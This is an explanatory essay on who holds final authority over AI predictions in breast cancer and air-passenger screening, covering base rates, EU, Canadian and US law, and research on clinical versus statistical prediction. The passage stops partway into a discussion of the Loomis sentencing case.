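# Human final authority over AI predictions in public health and security screening

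## What screening systems predict and who can overrule them

Screening means checking many people, most of whom show no sign of the problem, to select a few for closer examination. Health services screen for breast cancer and tuberculosis. Border and police agencies screen travellers for links to terrorism and serious crime. Both can use predictive models, which are programs that estimate from patterns in data how likely a person is to have the condition or pose the threat. Governments also use population-level forecasts, such as the expected course of an epidemic, to set policy.

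A model's output has an effect only when a person or machine acts on it. Final authority is the power to make the decision that takes effect, including the power to reject the model's output. Many people hold that a human must keep this power. This requirement is hard to define because a screening system involves several decisions, and a human can control some of them while having no say in the rest.

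### A mammogram and a plane ticket

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned women having routine mammograms to screening with or without a program called Transpara. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how radiologists used the program. Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, set so that roughly a tenth of examinations fell at each level. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The riskiest 1% carried an extra label, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

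That label is a flag, which marks a person for further examination. Anyone without a flag is cleared, but only by the model. A false positive occurs when the model flags someone who does not have the condition, and a false negative occurs when it clears someone who does.

Suppose a man books a flight from Istanbul to Vienna. Under *Directive (EU) 2016/681 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the airline sends his booking record to a national office, the passenger information unit, 24 to 48 hours before departure and again once everyone has boarded. The unit may compare the record with police databases and preset criteria. A staff member must review any match before the unit passes his details to the police or another authority. The European system produces matches rather than numerical scores, but an agency that scored passengers would face the same decisions.

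### Five decisions behind one flag

Someone has to decide whether to screen, and whom. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to breast screening every 18 months to two years. In the United Kingdom, an expert committee advises ministers on screening programmes, according to Public Health England. A country can also decide against screening. WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) describes how Ukraine compared mass breast screening with faster diagnosis of women who already have symptoms, and concluded that faster diagnosis had the best chance of reducing deaths quickly. For air passengers, the directive covers flights between the EU and the rest of the world, and each member state decides which flights within the EU to add, if any.

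Someone must also decide what a screening system should predict. Transpara's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, including over 10,000 cancers marked up from biopsy results. Some of these cancers had been visible on earlier mammograms, but radiologists had missed them. The target is therefore, roughly, cancer that a biopsy would confirm. That still leaves a choice, because some cancers grow so slowly that finding them does more harm than good, and a model built to find only the dangerous ones would presumably flag different women. The target for passenger screening is less clear, because no test like a biopsy can settle whether someone "may be involved" in terrorism or serious crime, as the directive puts it. Serious crime here means any of a list of offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

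*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) uses an example from hiring to show how much this choice can matter. A firm that wants a model to find good employees has to define "good". If it picks "rarely late", and poorer applicants live further from work, the model will rate them lower however well they do the job. The harm comes from the definition, so a more accurate model would only follow that definition more closely.

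The threshold is the score above which the system flags a person. The MASAI team set the threshold for its extra label at 9.8, on a finer version of the ten-point scale, because that cut-off picked out the top 1% of the women screened. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used a different program, with scores from 0 to 100, and a cut-off of 40. Earlier work had chosen that cut-off so that the program would clear healthy women as reliably as the average radiologist. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also sends more healthy women for tests. There is a formula for the best threshold, but someone must first decide how many needless recalls are acceptable to find one extra cancer, which the scores can't determine. When a system works by criteria, as the passenger system does, loosening or tightening the criteria has the same effect as moving a threshold.

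At this stage, a human looks at the person for the first time. A radiologist opens the woman's images and decides whether to recall her, or refers a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together. A member of the passenger unit's staff looks at the match and decides whether the police need to act on it. A decision by either that departs from the model's output is an override.

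The last step is the action that follows a flag. A woman recalled after a mammogram has further tests before any cancer diagnosis. WHO's *Recommendations for tools for systematic screening for TB disease* likewise requires a positive screening result to lead to a diagnostic test that confirms the disease or rules it out. A passenger's match can lead to further examination, but the directive bars the authorities from taking any decision that seriously affects him based on automated processing alone. The harm from a false positive depends heavily on what action follows. A woman recalled when she doesn't have cancer faces anxiety and perhaps an unnecessary invasive procedure. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* lists both harms. A traveller flagged by mistake might lose ten minutes at a desk or miss his flight, depending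 on what the agency has decided a flag leads to.

### What "the human decides" can mean

These decisions fall on two levels. The reviewer, such as a radiologist or border officer, holds case-level authority, which is final authority over what happens to one screened person. The policy-maker, such as a minister, health board or police unit, holds rule-level authority, which is final authority over whether to use a model, what it predicts, where its threshold lies and what follows from a flag. The choice of action involves both levels, because the rules usually set out what may follow a flag and leave the reviewer some discretion to choose among those outcomes.

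So an agency that says "a human always decides" could be telling the truth about any of the five decisions. It might mean that a doctor signs every recall, or that a committee once approved a threshold and nobody has looked at an individual case since. Anyone who wants to know how much protection this offers has to ask which decision the agency means.

The two levels also affect each other. The people who wrote the trial's rules told radiologists to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, which narrowed the radiologists' discretion in those cases. The rules also required only one reader for scores of 1 to 9, which removed the second reader from about nine mammograms in ten. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings in the group with AI and 109,692 in the slightly smaller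 group without it, a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading work. A radiologist still made the final decision on every woman, but the AI score determined how many radiologists read her mammogram.

European Union rules require staff to review every positive match among air passengers individually, but do not require such review for passengers who match nothing. Because staff look only at the matches, they can correct false positives but not false negatives. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so radiologists could in principle correct both kinds of error.

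European law also requires human control over the criteria. The passenger unit has to set them and review them regularly with the police and other authorities. The commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes a further restriction from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Because the criteria must be "pre-determined", units may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. Control over the criteria is separate from the handling of individual matches, and a unit could do either one well and the other badly.

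Formal authority is the right to overrule a model, while effective authority is the time, information, skill and freedom a person needs to use that right. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes a warning that people may "rubber stamp" a decision an algorithm has prepared, "not having the time, context or skills" to judge the case properly. They may also follow the computer to shift responsibility away from themselves. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output when available evidence shows that it is wrong, can weaken effective authority even in reviewers with plenty of time.

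*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work to list four things an overseer needs. These are an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on their own judgment, the power to intervene effectively, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. An organisation chart shows at most the power to intervene, and often only the formal authority to do so. The MASAI rules partly addressed skill by allowing only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read images alone.

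None of this yet amounts to accountability, which means that an identified person or body must explain a decision, can be made to correct it and can face consequences for it. A reviewer's name on a form identifies a person but doesn't necessarily meet the other conditions. It is also hard to justify blaming a reviewer who had the right to object but no real chance to do so.

### How often a flag is right

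How much work there is for a reviewer depends on how often the flags are wrong, and that is easy to misjudge. Four quantities matter:

- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags.
- Specificity is the share of everyone else that it clears.
- The base rate is the share of the screened population that has the condition or poses the threat.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have the condition or pose the threat.

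"99.9% accurate" usually describes something closer to specificity, though people often take it for the positive predictive value. The two can differ greatly.

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 800 have breast cancer. With a sensitivity of 80%, it flags 640 of them and misses 160. With a specificity of 98.5%, it wrongly flags 1.5% of the other 99,200 women, or 1,488. Suppose an agency also screens 10 million travellers, of whom 100 are real threats, using a system with higher sensitivity and specificity.

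| | Women | Travellers |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Real cases | 800 | 100 |
| Base rate | 0.8% | 0.001% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| True flags | 640 | 90 |
| Missed cases | 160 | 10 |
| False flags | 1,488 | about 10,000 |
| Positive predictive value | about 30% | under 1% |

The system for travellers is better at finding real cases and better at leaving everyone else alone, and more than 99% of its flags are wrong. The base rate does all the damage. In general:

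positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

When the base rate is tiny, false positives far outnumber true positives unless specificity is almost perfect. To match the 30% positive predictive value in the cancer example, the travellers' system could produce only about 210 false flags, or one for every 48,000 harmless travellers. At 99.9% specificity, it produces one for every thousand.

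An individual traveller has only a one in a thousand chance of a false flag, compared with about one in 67 for a healthy woman in the cancer example. But almost all flags are false, so the officer who reviews them would work through about 112 for each real threat. She could dismiss every flag unread and be right 99% of the time.

Both examples are illustrations, though the cancer one is close to real results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 98.5% in the group screened with AI. The base rate is also similar, since screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group and another 1.55 surfaced between screening rounds, a total of about eight. Of the 1,110 women whom the radiologists recalled, 338 (30%) had cancer. A screening programme learns about its false negatives from the cancers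 that surface between rounds, but an agency that clears a dangerous traveller may never find out.

Those figures are for radiologists working with the program. The program's scores alone would be a much worse test for cancer. About a tenth of examinations scored 10, and even if every cancer had been among them, only about 8% of the women in that group would have had cancer. The radiologists reviewed a long list of mostly healthy women and recalled far fewer of them.

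The figures for travellers have no such basis. A published figure for European passenger data is less extreme but still poor. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, published by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that the Court of Justice cited the European Commission's own finding that the automated analysis wrongly identified five out of six people. That would mean a positive predictive value of about 17%. The European system also looks for people already in police databases, and for serious crime as well as terrorism, so its base rate is presumably much higher than one in 100,000.

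### Who acts, and who watches

Writers on the subject classify the division of labour between human and system by the human's position relative to "the loop", the cycle in which the system takes in data and produces a result. Usage varies, but there are three main arrangements.

In the most familiar arrangement, the human decides with advice from the model. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, separate two ways of doing this in medicine. The clinician can form a view before seeing the model's output, or can have the output from the start. MASAI combined the two, since radiologists could see the risk score while reading the mammograms, but the marks pointing to suspicious spots appeared only after a first look.

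A model can also help determine which cases humans discuss while leaving the final decision to them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the program's result, and the program acted as an independent third reader. If its score passed a set limit, the case went to the radiologists' joint meeting even if neither of them had flagged it.

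Under supervision, the system proceeds on its own and a human may step in. Chiodo and colleagues are sceptical of supervision in which the human can only stop the process, which they call "trivial monitoring". In their route-planner example, a driver who can only accept or reject one route has much less influence than a driver who chooses from several, or one who answers questions while the program works out the route.

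A human supervisor can have formal authority over a system without effective authority, as happened when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The safety driver was formally able to take the wheel at any time. But the car had driven itself for 19 minutes with nothing for her to do, and she was looking down when the warning came, 0.2 seconds before impact.

Finally, the system can act alone. Medical proposals for this mostly concern normal results. Jia and colleagues discuss biopsies of the large bowel, about 30 to 40% of which are normal, and suggest that a program could report some of the normal ones without a pathologist. Abnormal results would still go to a pathologist, even when the program's confidence was high, because more is at stake. So would samples that the program cannot handle reliably. Air passenger screening already works this way routinely, since a passenger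 whose record matches nothing proceeds without anyone having looked at it.

A system that acts alone on each case may still be controlled by people who chose its target and threshold and can change them or switch it off. Chiodo and colleagues use the term "human-in-command" for a human who determines how a system works at this high level, which is close to rule-level authority.

There are four main views on who should have the last word. One is that a human must decide each case, because a person whom the state or a hospital singles out should get a judgment from someone who can understand their situation and answer for the result. Another is that the decision should go to whichever judge, human or machine, makes fewer or less harmful mistakes. A third is that humans should control the rules, including the target, the threshold and the consequences of a flag, and let the system apply them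 without case-by-case overrides. The fourth, which Jia and colleagues hold for medicine, is that authority should vary with the kind of decision. For example, a model might clear a normal biopsy by itself, while a doctor would decide on anything that could be cancer.

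## The view that a human must decide each case

People who hold this view want a human to decide each case, even where a model would make fewer mistakes. They think a hospital or agency that singles someone out owes that person something that better predictions can't provide. They disagree about what that is, which matters in practice because giving someone an explanation may require a different role for humans than giving them sympathy.

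### A judgment on the person's own circumstances

Suppose a man flying from Istanbul to Vienna bought a one-way ticket the night before, paid in cash and checked no bags, which matches one of the passenger unit's criteria. He booked late because he is going to his father's funeral. A booking record has no field for that, and the people who wrote the criterion could not have listed every innocent reason to book late. An officer who hears his explanation can take it into account at once, even if she has never seen a case like it.

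Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls the idea behind this view individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this idea. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly objects to judges using predictive algorithms, because the algorithms draw their authority from facts about populations, whereas legal judgments have historically drawn theirs from careful examination of the individual.

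Spelled out for screening, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. An institution that singles someone out for a burden owes them a judgment on their own circumstances.
2. Those circumstances can include facts that nobody foresaw when building the model.
3. A model can only apply what it learned from other cases to the inputs it receives.
4. So a human who can take in unforeseen facts must have final authority over the case.

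The claims about unforeseen facts are hard to dispute, but they don't by themselves show that a human must decide each case. If those facts matter only because ignoring them causes mistakes, then a model that makes fewer mistakes overall should still be preferred. The argument works only if its opening premise means that people are owed individual judgment even when it doesn't improve the average result.

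A well-known puzzle about legal evidence makes this view more plausible than it may sound. In a 1977 book, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers sue one spectator, picked at random, for the price of a ticket. There is a 50.1% chance that he sneaked in, which looks like enough to win a civil case, since the claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not. Yet many lawyers and philosophers think the court should not find against him. One explanation is that the evidence has nothing to do with him in particular, since it would be the same if he had paid. Their objection can't just be about accuracy, because a court that found against every spectator would be right slightly more often than wrong.

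Some kinds of screening resemble the rodeo much more than others. The match on the man's booking is fairly close to it, because he would have matched whether or not he was a smuggler. A mammogram is less like it because, although the program learned what tumours look like from other women, it examines images of this woman's own breast, which a tumour would usually change. A flag also doesn't settle a case, and few people think a doctor must know about a woman's life before offering her a second scan. The argument is therefore strongest where the measure that follows a flag is itself a serious burden, such as a missed flight, a refusal of entry or a night in a cell.

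The main objection is that humans generalise from groups too, as the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). A radiologist worries about a mass with spiky edges because earlier masses like it turned out to be cancer. The officer who believes the man's story relies on her sense of how grieving people talk. If individual justice means judging without any generalisation, human decisions don't provide it either.

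Humans can also generalise unfairly. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that received far more applications than it had places in the 1980s, and developed a program to sort them. The school trained the program on staff decisions from earlier years. The program discriminated against women and against people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff had done so, even though they had presumably read the applications one at a time.

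Supporters can give up the claim that humans avoid generalising and make the weaker claim that a human can add to a model's fixed list of inputs. The officer can ask why the man booked so late, decide that his answer matters, and phone the funeral home. This reply seems right, but it only helps if the reviewer can learn something new. The staff member who checks a match at the passenger unit may be looking at the same record the computer used, hours before the man lands. She can search other databases, but she can't ask him anything. A reviewer with only the model's inputs may predict better or worse than the model, but she can't supply the missing facts. The argument therefore supports giving the decision to someone who can speak to the person, in this case the officer at the airport.

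Letting reviewers decide what matters can also make outcomes depend on the reviewer. In 2011 figures for the busiest judges at one office of the US Social Security Administration, some judges granted fewer than 10% of disability claims and others more than 90%. Supporters of individual judgment are right that consistency is only a virtue among cases that are alike, and that a model that doesn't account for some difference between two people will treat unlike cases alike. But with a spread that wide, some of those claimants probably lost because of who heard their case rather than because of their own circumstances.

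The argument, as stated, covers only people on whom an institution places a burden. That works for air travel, where a passenger whom the system clears has no complaint, but it works less well in medicine. A woman with cancer whom a program wrongly clears suffers much worse harm than a healthy woman it recalls. If she too is owed a human judgment, someone has to look at every mammogram, as the radiologists in MASAI did, not only the flagged ones.

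### Reasons that the person can answer

Another argument for human decisions is that officials owe reasons to the people they burden, and that those reasons must come from someone who can weigh a reply and change the decision. Courts have long taken this idea seriously. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York had to give welfare recipients a hearing before ending their benefits, where they could present their case in person to whoever would decide it.

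A person who knows why an agency stopped him can point out that it has confused him with someone else. He may also be able to tell whether it discriminated against him, which Zuiderveen Borgesius notes is difficult when a system is opaque. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that work on human oversight usually centres on the professional who operates the system. Ji thinks it should also ask whether the person subject to the decision has room to understand it, question it and reshape it. By that standard, an officer's careful review of every flag is not enough if the officer never tells the traveller anything.

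One objection is that people already accept decisions based on instruments that no official can fully explain. A court can convict a driver based on a breathalyser reading. The driver can find out what the device measures and how reliable it is, and can challenge the reading if the police didn't calibrate it, but nobody has to explain the physics to him. An agency could do the same for a model by publishing what it predicts and how often it is wrong, and by telling each person which parts of their record counted against them. This might even be more honest than an official's explanation, since people can decide first and find their reasons afterwards.

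However, a breathalyser measures what the law forbids, whereas a risk score estimates what one person might do from what other people did. Telling a traveller that "smugglers often book like this" gives him nothing to answer, because the statement may be true even if he is innocent. He can answer "Why did you book so late?", but the question is useful only if the person asking has the authority to accept his answer.

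This is a good argument for letting people appeal to a human who can overturn the model's decision, but a weaker one for having a human decide every case from the start. Letting the model decide and giving a hearing to anyone who objects might work just as well. That depends on how long the appeal takes and whether the agency can undo the harm. It can pay back a benefit that it wrongly stopped, but it can't make up for a funeral that someone missed because of its mistake. Appeals also don't help people who never find out that a model flagged them.

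The argument is harder to apply to security screening, because agencies often keep their criteria secret so that smugglers can't evade them. A human reviewer then gives the traveller no more reasons than a computer would. A supporter could respond that the secrecy is a separate wrong, or that a judge should see the criteria on the traveller's behalf. Either way, adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself produce the explanation that the argument demands.

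### Dignity and sympathy

Some people object to automated decisions even when the explanations are good and the appeals are quick, because they think deciding someone's fate by calculation is demeaning. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues, 2026) holds that dignity can't be reduced to calculation, and criticises systems that reduce people to datapoints for prediction and control. It argues for absolute limits on high-stakes automation, which an institution could not get around by obtaining nominal consent.

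Solove and Matsumi (2024) criticise the case for automation on similar grounds. They use "Awful Human Argument" for the claim that humans often decide badly and machines can do better, and "Better Together Argument" for the claim that machines can improve human decisions. They doubt both arguments for decisions about people, because they think algorithms change the nature of a decision. If they are right, comparing error rates is incomplete, because the human and the machine aren't doing the same job.

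One reason to want a human to decide might be empathy. An official who has been frightened, or ill, or stuck in an airport can recognise what a decision means to the person in front of her. But plenty of officials are cold, and some are cruel. More importantly, the person who shows sympathy doesn't have to be the one who decides. Breast screening often works this way already. The radiologist who reads a woman's mammogram may never meet her, and other staff look after her when she comes back for tests. If a program chose whom to recall and the same staff looked after her, she would lose very little warmth. A wrongful search is also humiliating even when a kind officer orders it, so a model with fewer false flags than the officer would spare some people that humiliation.

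Supporters can reply that sympathy is worth much less from someone who has no power, such as a clerk who says "I'm sorry, the system won't let me." People want a hearing partly because it might change the outcome. This is a fair point, but it makes the argument from empathy depend on the argument from reasons, since the person still needs somebody who can respond to what he says.

The remaining reason for this view is a conviction that certain decisions about people should not come from a calculation, whatever the results. It is hard to argue anyone into or out of it. People seem to hold it much more strongly about prison or deportation than about an invitation to a second mammogram, so it may not support a single rule for both.

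Supporters usually add that a human decision gives the affected person somebody to hold responsible, since a program can't apologise to a tribunal or lose its job. Critics answer that the institution can explain itself and pay compensation without a human reviewer, and that a reviewer who signs hundreds of outputs a day may simply take the blame for them. Supporters respond that a reviewer with enough time and power could fairly be held responsible. The dispute depends largely on what has happened when such decisions went wrong.

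### What "solely" means in European law

Lawmakers have adopted parts of this view without settling which argument for it they accept. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) observed that European law had recognized such a right and that American law was moving toward one, especially in criminal justice, but that no jurisdiction had defined it precisely.

The best-known version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on health data.

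Even where the exceptions for contracts and consent apply, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result, but this human review comes after the automated decision. Where a law authorises the automation, which is the more likely route for a public health service, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures" to protect the person. According to the regulation's preamble, these should include human intervention, but a preamble guides interpretation and doesn't create a duty by itself.

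Read literally, the word "solely" in Article 22 would let an agency escape the rule by paying someone to click "approve". Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* describes a problem with the law here and traces it to a misconception about how human judgment works alongside automated systems. European privacy regulators tried to close the gap in guidance finalised in 2018. Under that guidance, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

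That amounts to requiring effective authority, but the guidance gives no way to measure it. It sets no minimum time per case and doesn't specify whether the reviewer should form a view before seeing the score. A high rate of agreement with the model doesn't show whether reviewers have effective authority, because even reviewers who checked every case carefully would usually agree with an excellent model.

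In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered when a score itself counts as a decision, in a case (C-634/21) about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the company gave her a general outline and withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

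The Court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the score worked.

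The ruling significantly helps people who want human authority to be effective, because a bank employee's signature at the end of the process no longer guarantees that Article 22 doesn't apply. It is less clear how far the ruling applies to screening, since SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, while a hospital that runs a program on its own mammograms both produces the score and makes the final decision. The Court also did not define "strongly". Following the score in "almost every case" was evidently enough, but nobody knows whether 80% of cases would be, or what a reviewer would have to do differently for the score to count only as advice.

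The GDPR doesn't cover police work. A parallel law for the police, Directive (EU) 2016/680, prohibits seriously harmful decisions based solely on automated processing unless a law authorises them and provides for human intervention. Air passenger data has its own directive, which requires a person to review each match, and the Court of Justice has added conditions for that review.

### The AI Act's rules on oversight

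Privacy law gives rights to the person a decision affects, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mainly regulates how systems are designed. Developers of "high-risk" systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

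Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that the overseer be able to "remain aware" of it, particularly when the system makes recommendations for a human to decide on. An overseer who knows about the bias may still be swayed by it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a human be able to step in, which a supervisor could satisfy by watching a system that acts alone. People who believe in individual justice want a human to decide each case, which Article 14 does not require.

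The Act comes closest to their view in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that picks out a wanted person's face in a crowd. No one may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But the rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, if EU or national law treats the two-person check as disproportionate. A false match can do the most damage in these fields, and agencies in them are probably among the most likely to use the technology. The word "separately" suggests that the second person shouldn't simply confirm the first one's answer, but Article 14 doesn't specify whether they may know each other's answers or how much of the evidence each must see.

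None of these duties is in force yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, mentions biometrics and migration, and the National Law Review adds law enforcement.
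- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they form part of a product that already falls under EU safety law, such as a medical device. Mammography software would normally belong here.

If a system is already on the market on its compliance date, the Act applies to it only once its developer significantly changes the design. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. So a border agency that starts using a risk model in 2027 could run it unchanged for almost three years before Article 14 applied. A private clinic with an unchanged mammography program might never have to comply.

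The European Union also made two changes that affect the reviewer. The original Act required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Organisations now have to "take measures to support" that understanding, and are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level in any individual. Overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent, but there is no test of competence. The second change lets the European Commission limit specific duties, including those in Article 14, for products under existing safety law where the product rules already protect people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to say which systems and duties this covers, so the exact oversight rules for medical software are not yet settled.

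### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, bases the human's role on the stakes of the decision. Federal departments complete a questionnaire about each system, and the answers place it at one of four impact levels, which range from brief, reversible effects to irreversible ones. Systems at the lower two levels may decide by themselves, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two.

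Canada's directive therefore requires a human to make each serious decision, but not minor ones. It also requires departments to explain decisions to the people affected, tell them how to challenge the result, and train the staff who review the system. It binds federal departments, which would include the border agency, but provinces run most hospitals and cancer screening programmes. The directive specifies when a human must decide, but not how much of the case that person must examine or how a department would show that they did more than approve a recommendation.

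The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, governs how US federal agencies use AI. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. This standard is broader than the GDPR's "solely", because a system can be the main basis for a decision that a human formally makes. Agencies must test these systems, assess their impact, train their operators and provide "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" suited to the use. People harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

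The memorandum gives agencies the most discretion. They decide what oversight is suitable and when an appeal is appropriate, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in some circumstances. National security systems are exempt. The memorandum also does not require a human to decide before the agency acts. Under Canada's rule for high-impact systems, an officer would have to decide the case of the man with the late booking before anything happened to him. An American agency might comply by having someone available to hear his complaint after he had missed the funeral.

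## The view that the more accurate judge should decide

None of these laws makes the human's role depend on whether the human decides better than the model would. Some people think it should, and would give the decision to whichever is more accurate. They argue that a woman with a tumour needs it found, whether by a person or a machine, and a harmless traveller needs the agency to leave him alone. They can point to research going back to the 1920s, in most of which the humans did worse.

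### Counsellors against a formula

In 1943, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin published a comparison of two ways of predicting the first college grades of 162 new students. One was a formula that used only the student's high school rank and aptitude test score. The other was the judgment of the university's counsellors, who had those two facts as well as other test results, notes from an earlier interviewer, and an eight-page form on matters such as hobbies and the books in the student's home. The counsellors also interviewed each student.

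The formula was slightly more accurate than the counsellors. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the counsellors did about as well as the formula for women and significantly worse for men. The formula's two facts explained 49% of the variation in the counsellors' predictions. About half of the variation therefore came from other sources, such as the interviews or inconsistency, and these did not make the counsellors more accurate than the formula.

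Psychologists call the counsellors' method clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the facts in their head. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines the facts. Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, gathered about 20 studies that compared the two. Statistical prediction did at least as well in all of them, after Meehl corrected his scoring of one study, which he had first counted as a win for the clinicians.

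Grove then led a much larger review, published in full as *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), of 136 studies on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violations and bankruptcy. The reviewers counted a difference in accuracy as decisive if it was about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the human was more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. The humans had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Their experience and training made little difference. The eight studies in which humans did better had nothing obvious in common, which disappointed the reviewers, who had hoped to find areas where human judgment was more accurate.

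Grove and Meehl think that ties should count for the formula, because it is usually cheaper. Someone who thinks institutions owe people a human judgment would count ties for the human. In 72 of the 136 studies, the human was about as accurate as the formula or better, so letting the human decide in those cases would have sacrificed little or no accuracy.

People's observations are still important in this research, even where a formula predicts better. A 1941 study compared psychiatric staff with a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale correctly predicted 90% of the remissions and the staff 52%. But most items on the scale were themselves clinical judgments, some as speculative as whether a patient had an "oral" or "anal" character. The psychiatrists' observations were evidently useful, and the scale was better at combining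 them. A mammography program examines the image itself, so we can't tell from these older studies how it compares with a radiologist.

### The professor with the broken leg

Meehl allowed one exception. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but a researcher then learns that he recently broke his leg and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to trust the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to matter in most cases. But there are many different rare facts like this, and together they could affect a sizable share of cases.

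But people can describe almost any override as a broken-leg case. Grove and Meehl answer that the cast is special because anyone can see it and everyone knows that a man in a hip cast stays at home. A parole board that thinks a prisoner has turned his life around could be wrong about the prisoner and about how a changed attitude affects his chances of reoffending.

The man who booked late for his father's funeral isn't quite a broken-leg case either. The officer can confirm the funeral with a phone call, but a real funeral doesn't rule out smuggling. A traveller who has the same name as a wanted man, but whose passport shows that he was born 20 years later, is much closer to Meehl's example.

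Still, the officer can let the grieving man through on weaker evidence than a hip cast. In the earlier example of 10 million travellers, more than 99% of flags were false. Such a flag means "check this person", and an officer who dismisses it after checking isn't contradicting the model's estimate that the traveller was probably harmless. The funeral explains the feature that made the man stand out, and that should be enough. Meehl's strict exception fits better when a reviewer wants to reject a model's confident prediction about someone.

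### The dilemma in the Loomis case

In "Supervising Automated Decisions", chapter 11 of *Money, Power, and AI* (2023), edited by Bednarz and Zalnieriute, Tatiana Cutts uses the research to argue that there is no good reason to use a predictive tool and have a human correct it case by case. She reasons that if the tool's errors are no more common than a human's and no less fairly spread across the population, a person who overrides its predictions will make decisions worse. If its errors are more common or less fairly spread, she argues, nobody should be using it.

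Cutts's main example is Eric Loomis. In 2013, a Wisconsin court convicted him of two charges relating to a drive-by shooting: attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a set of commercial tools that predict reoffending. The judge cited the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

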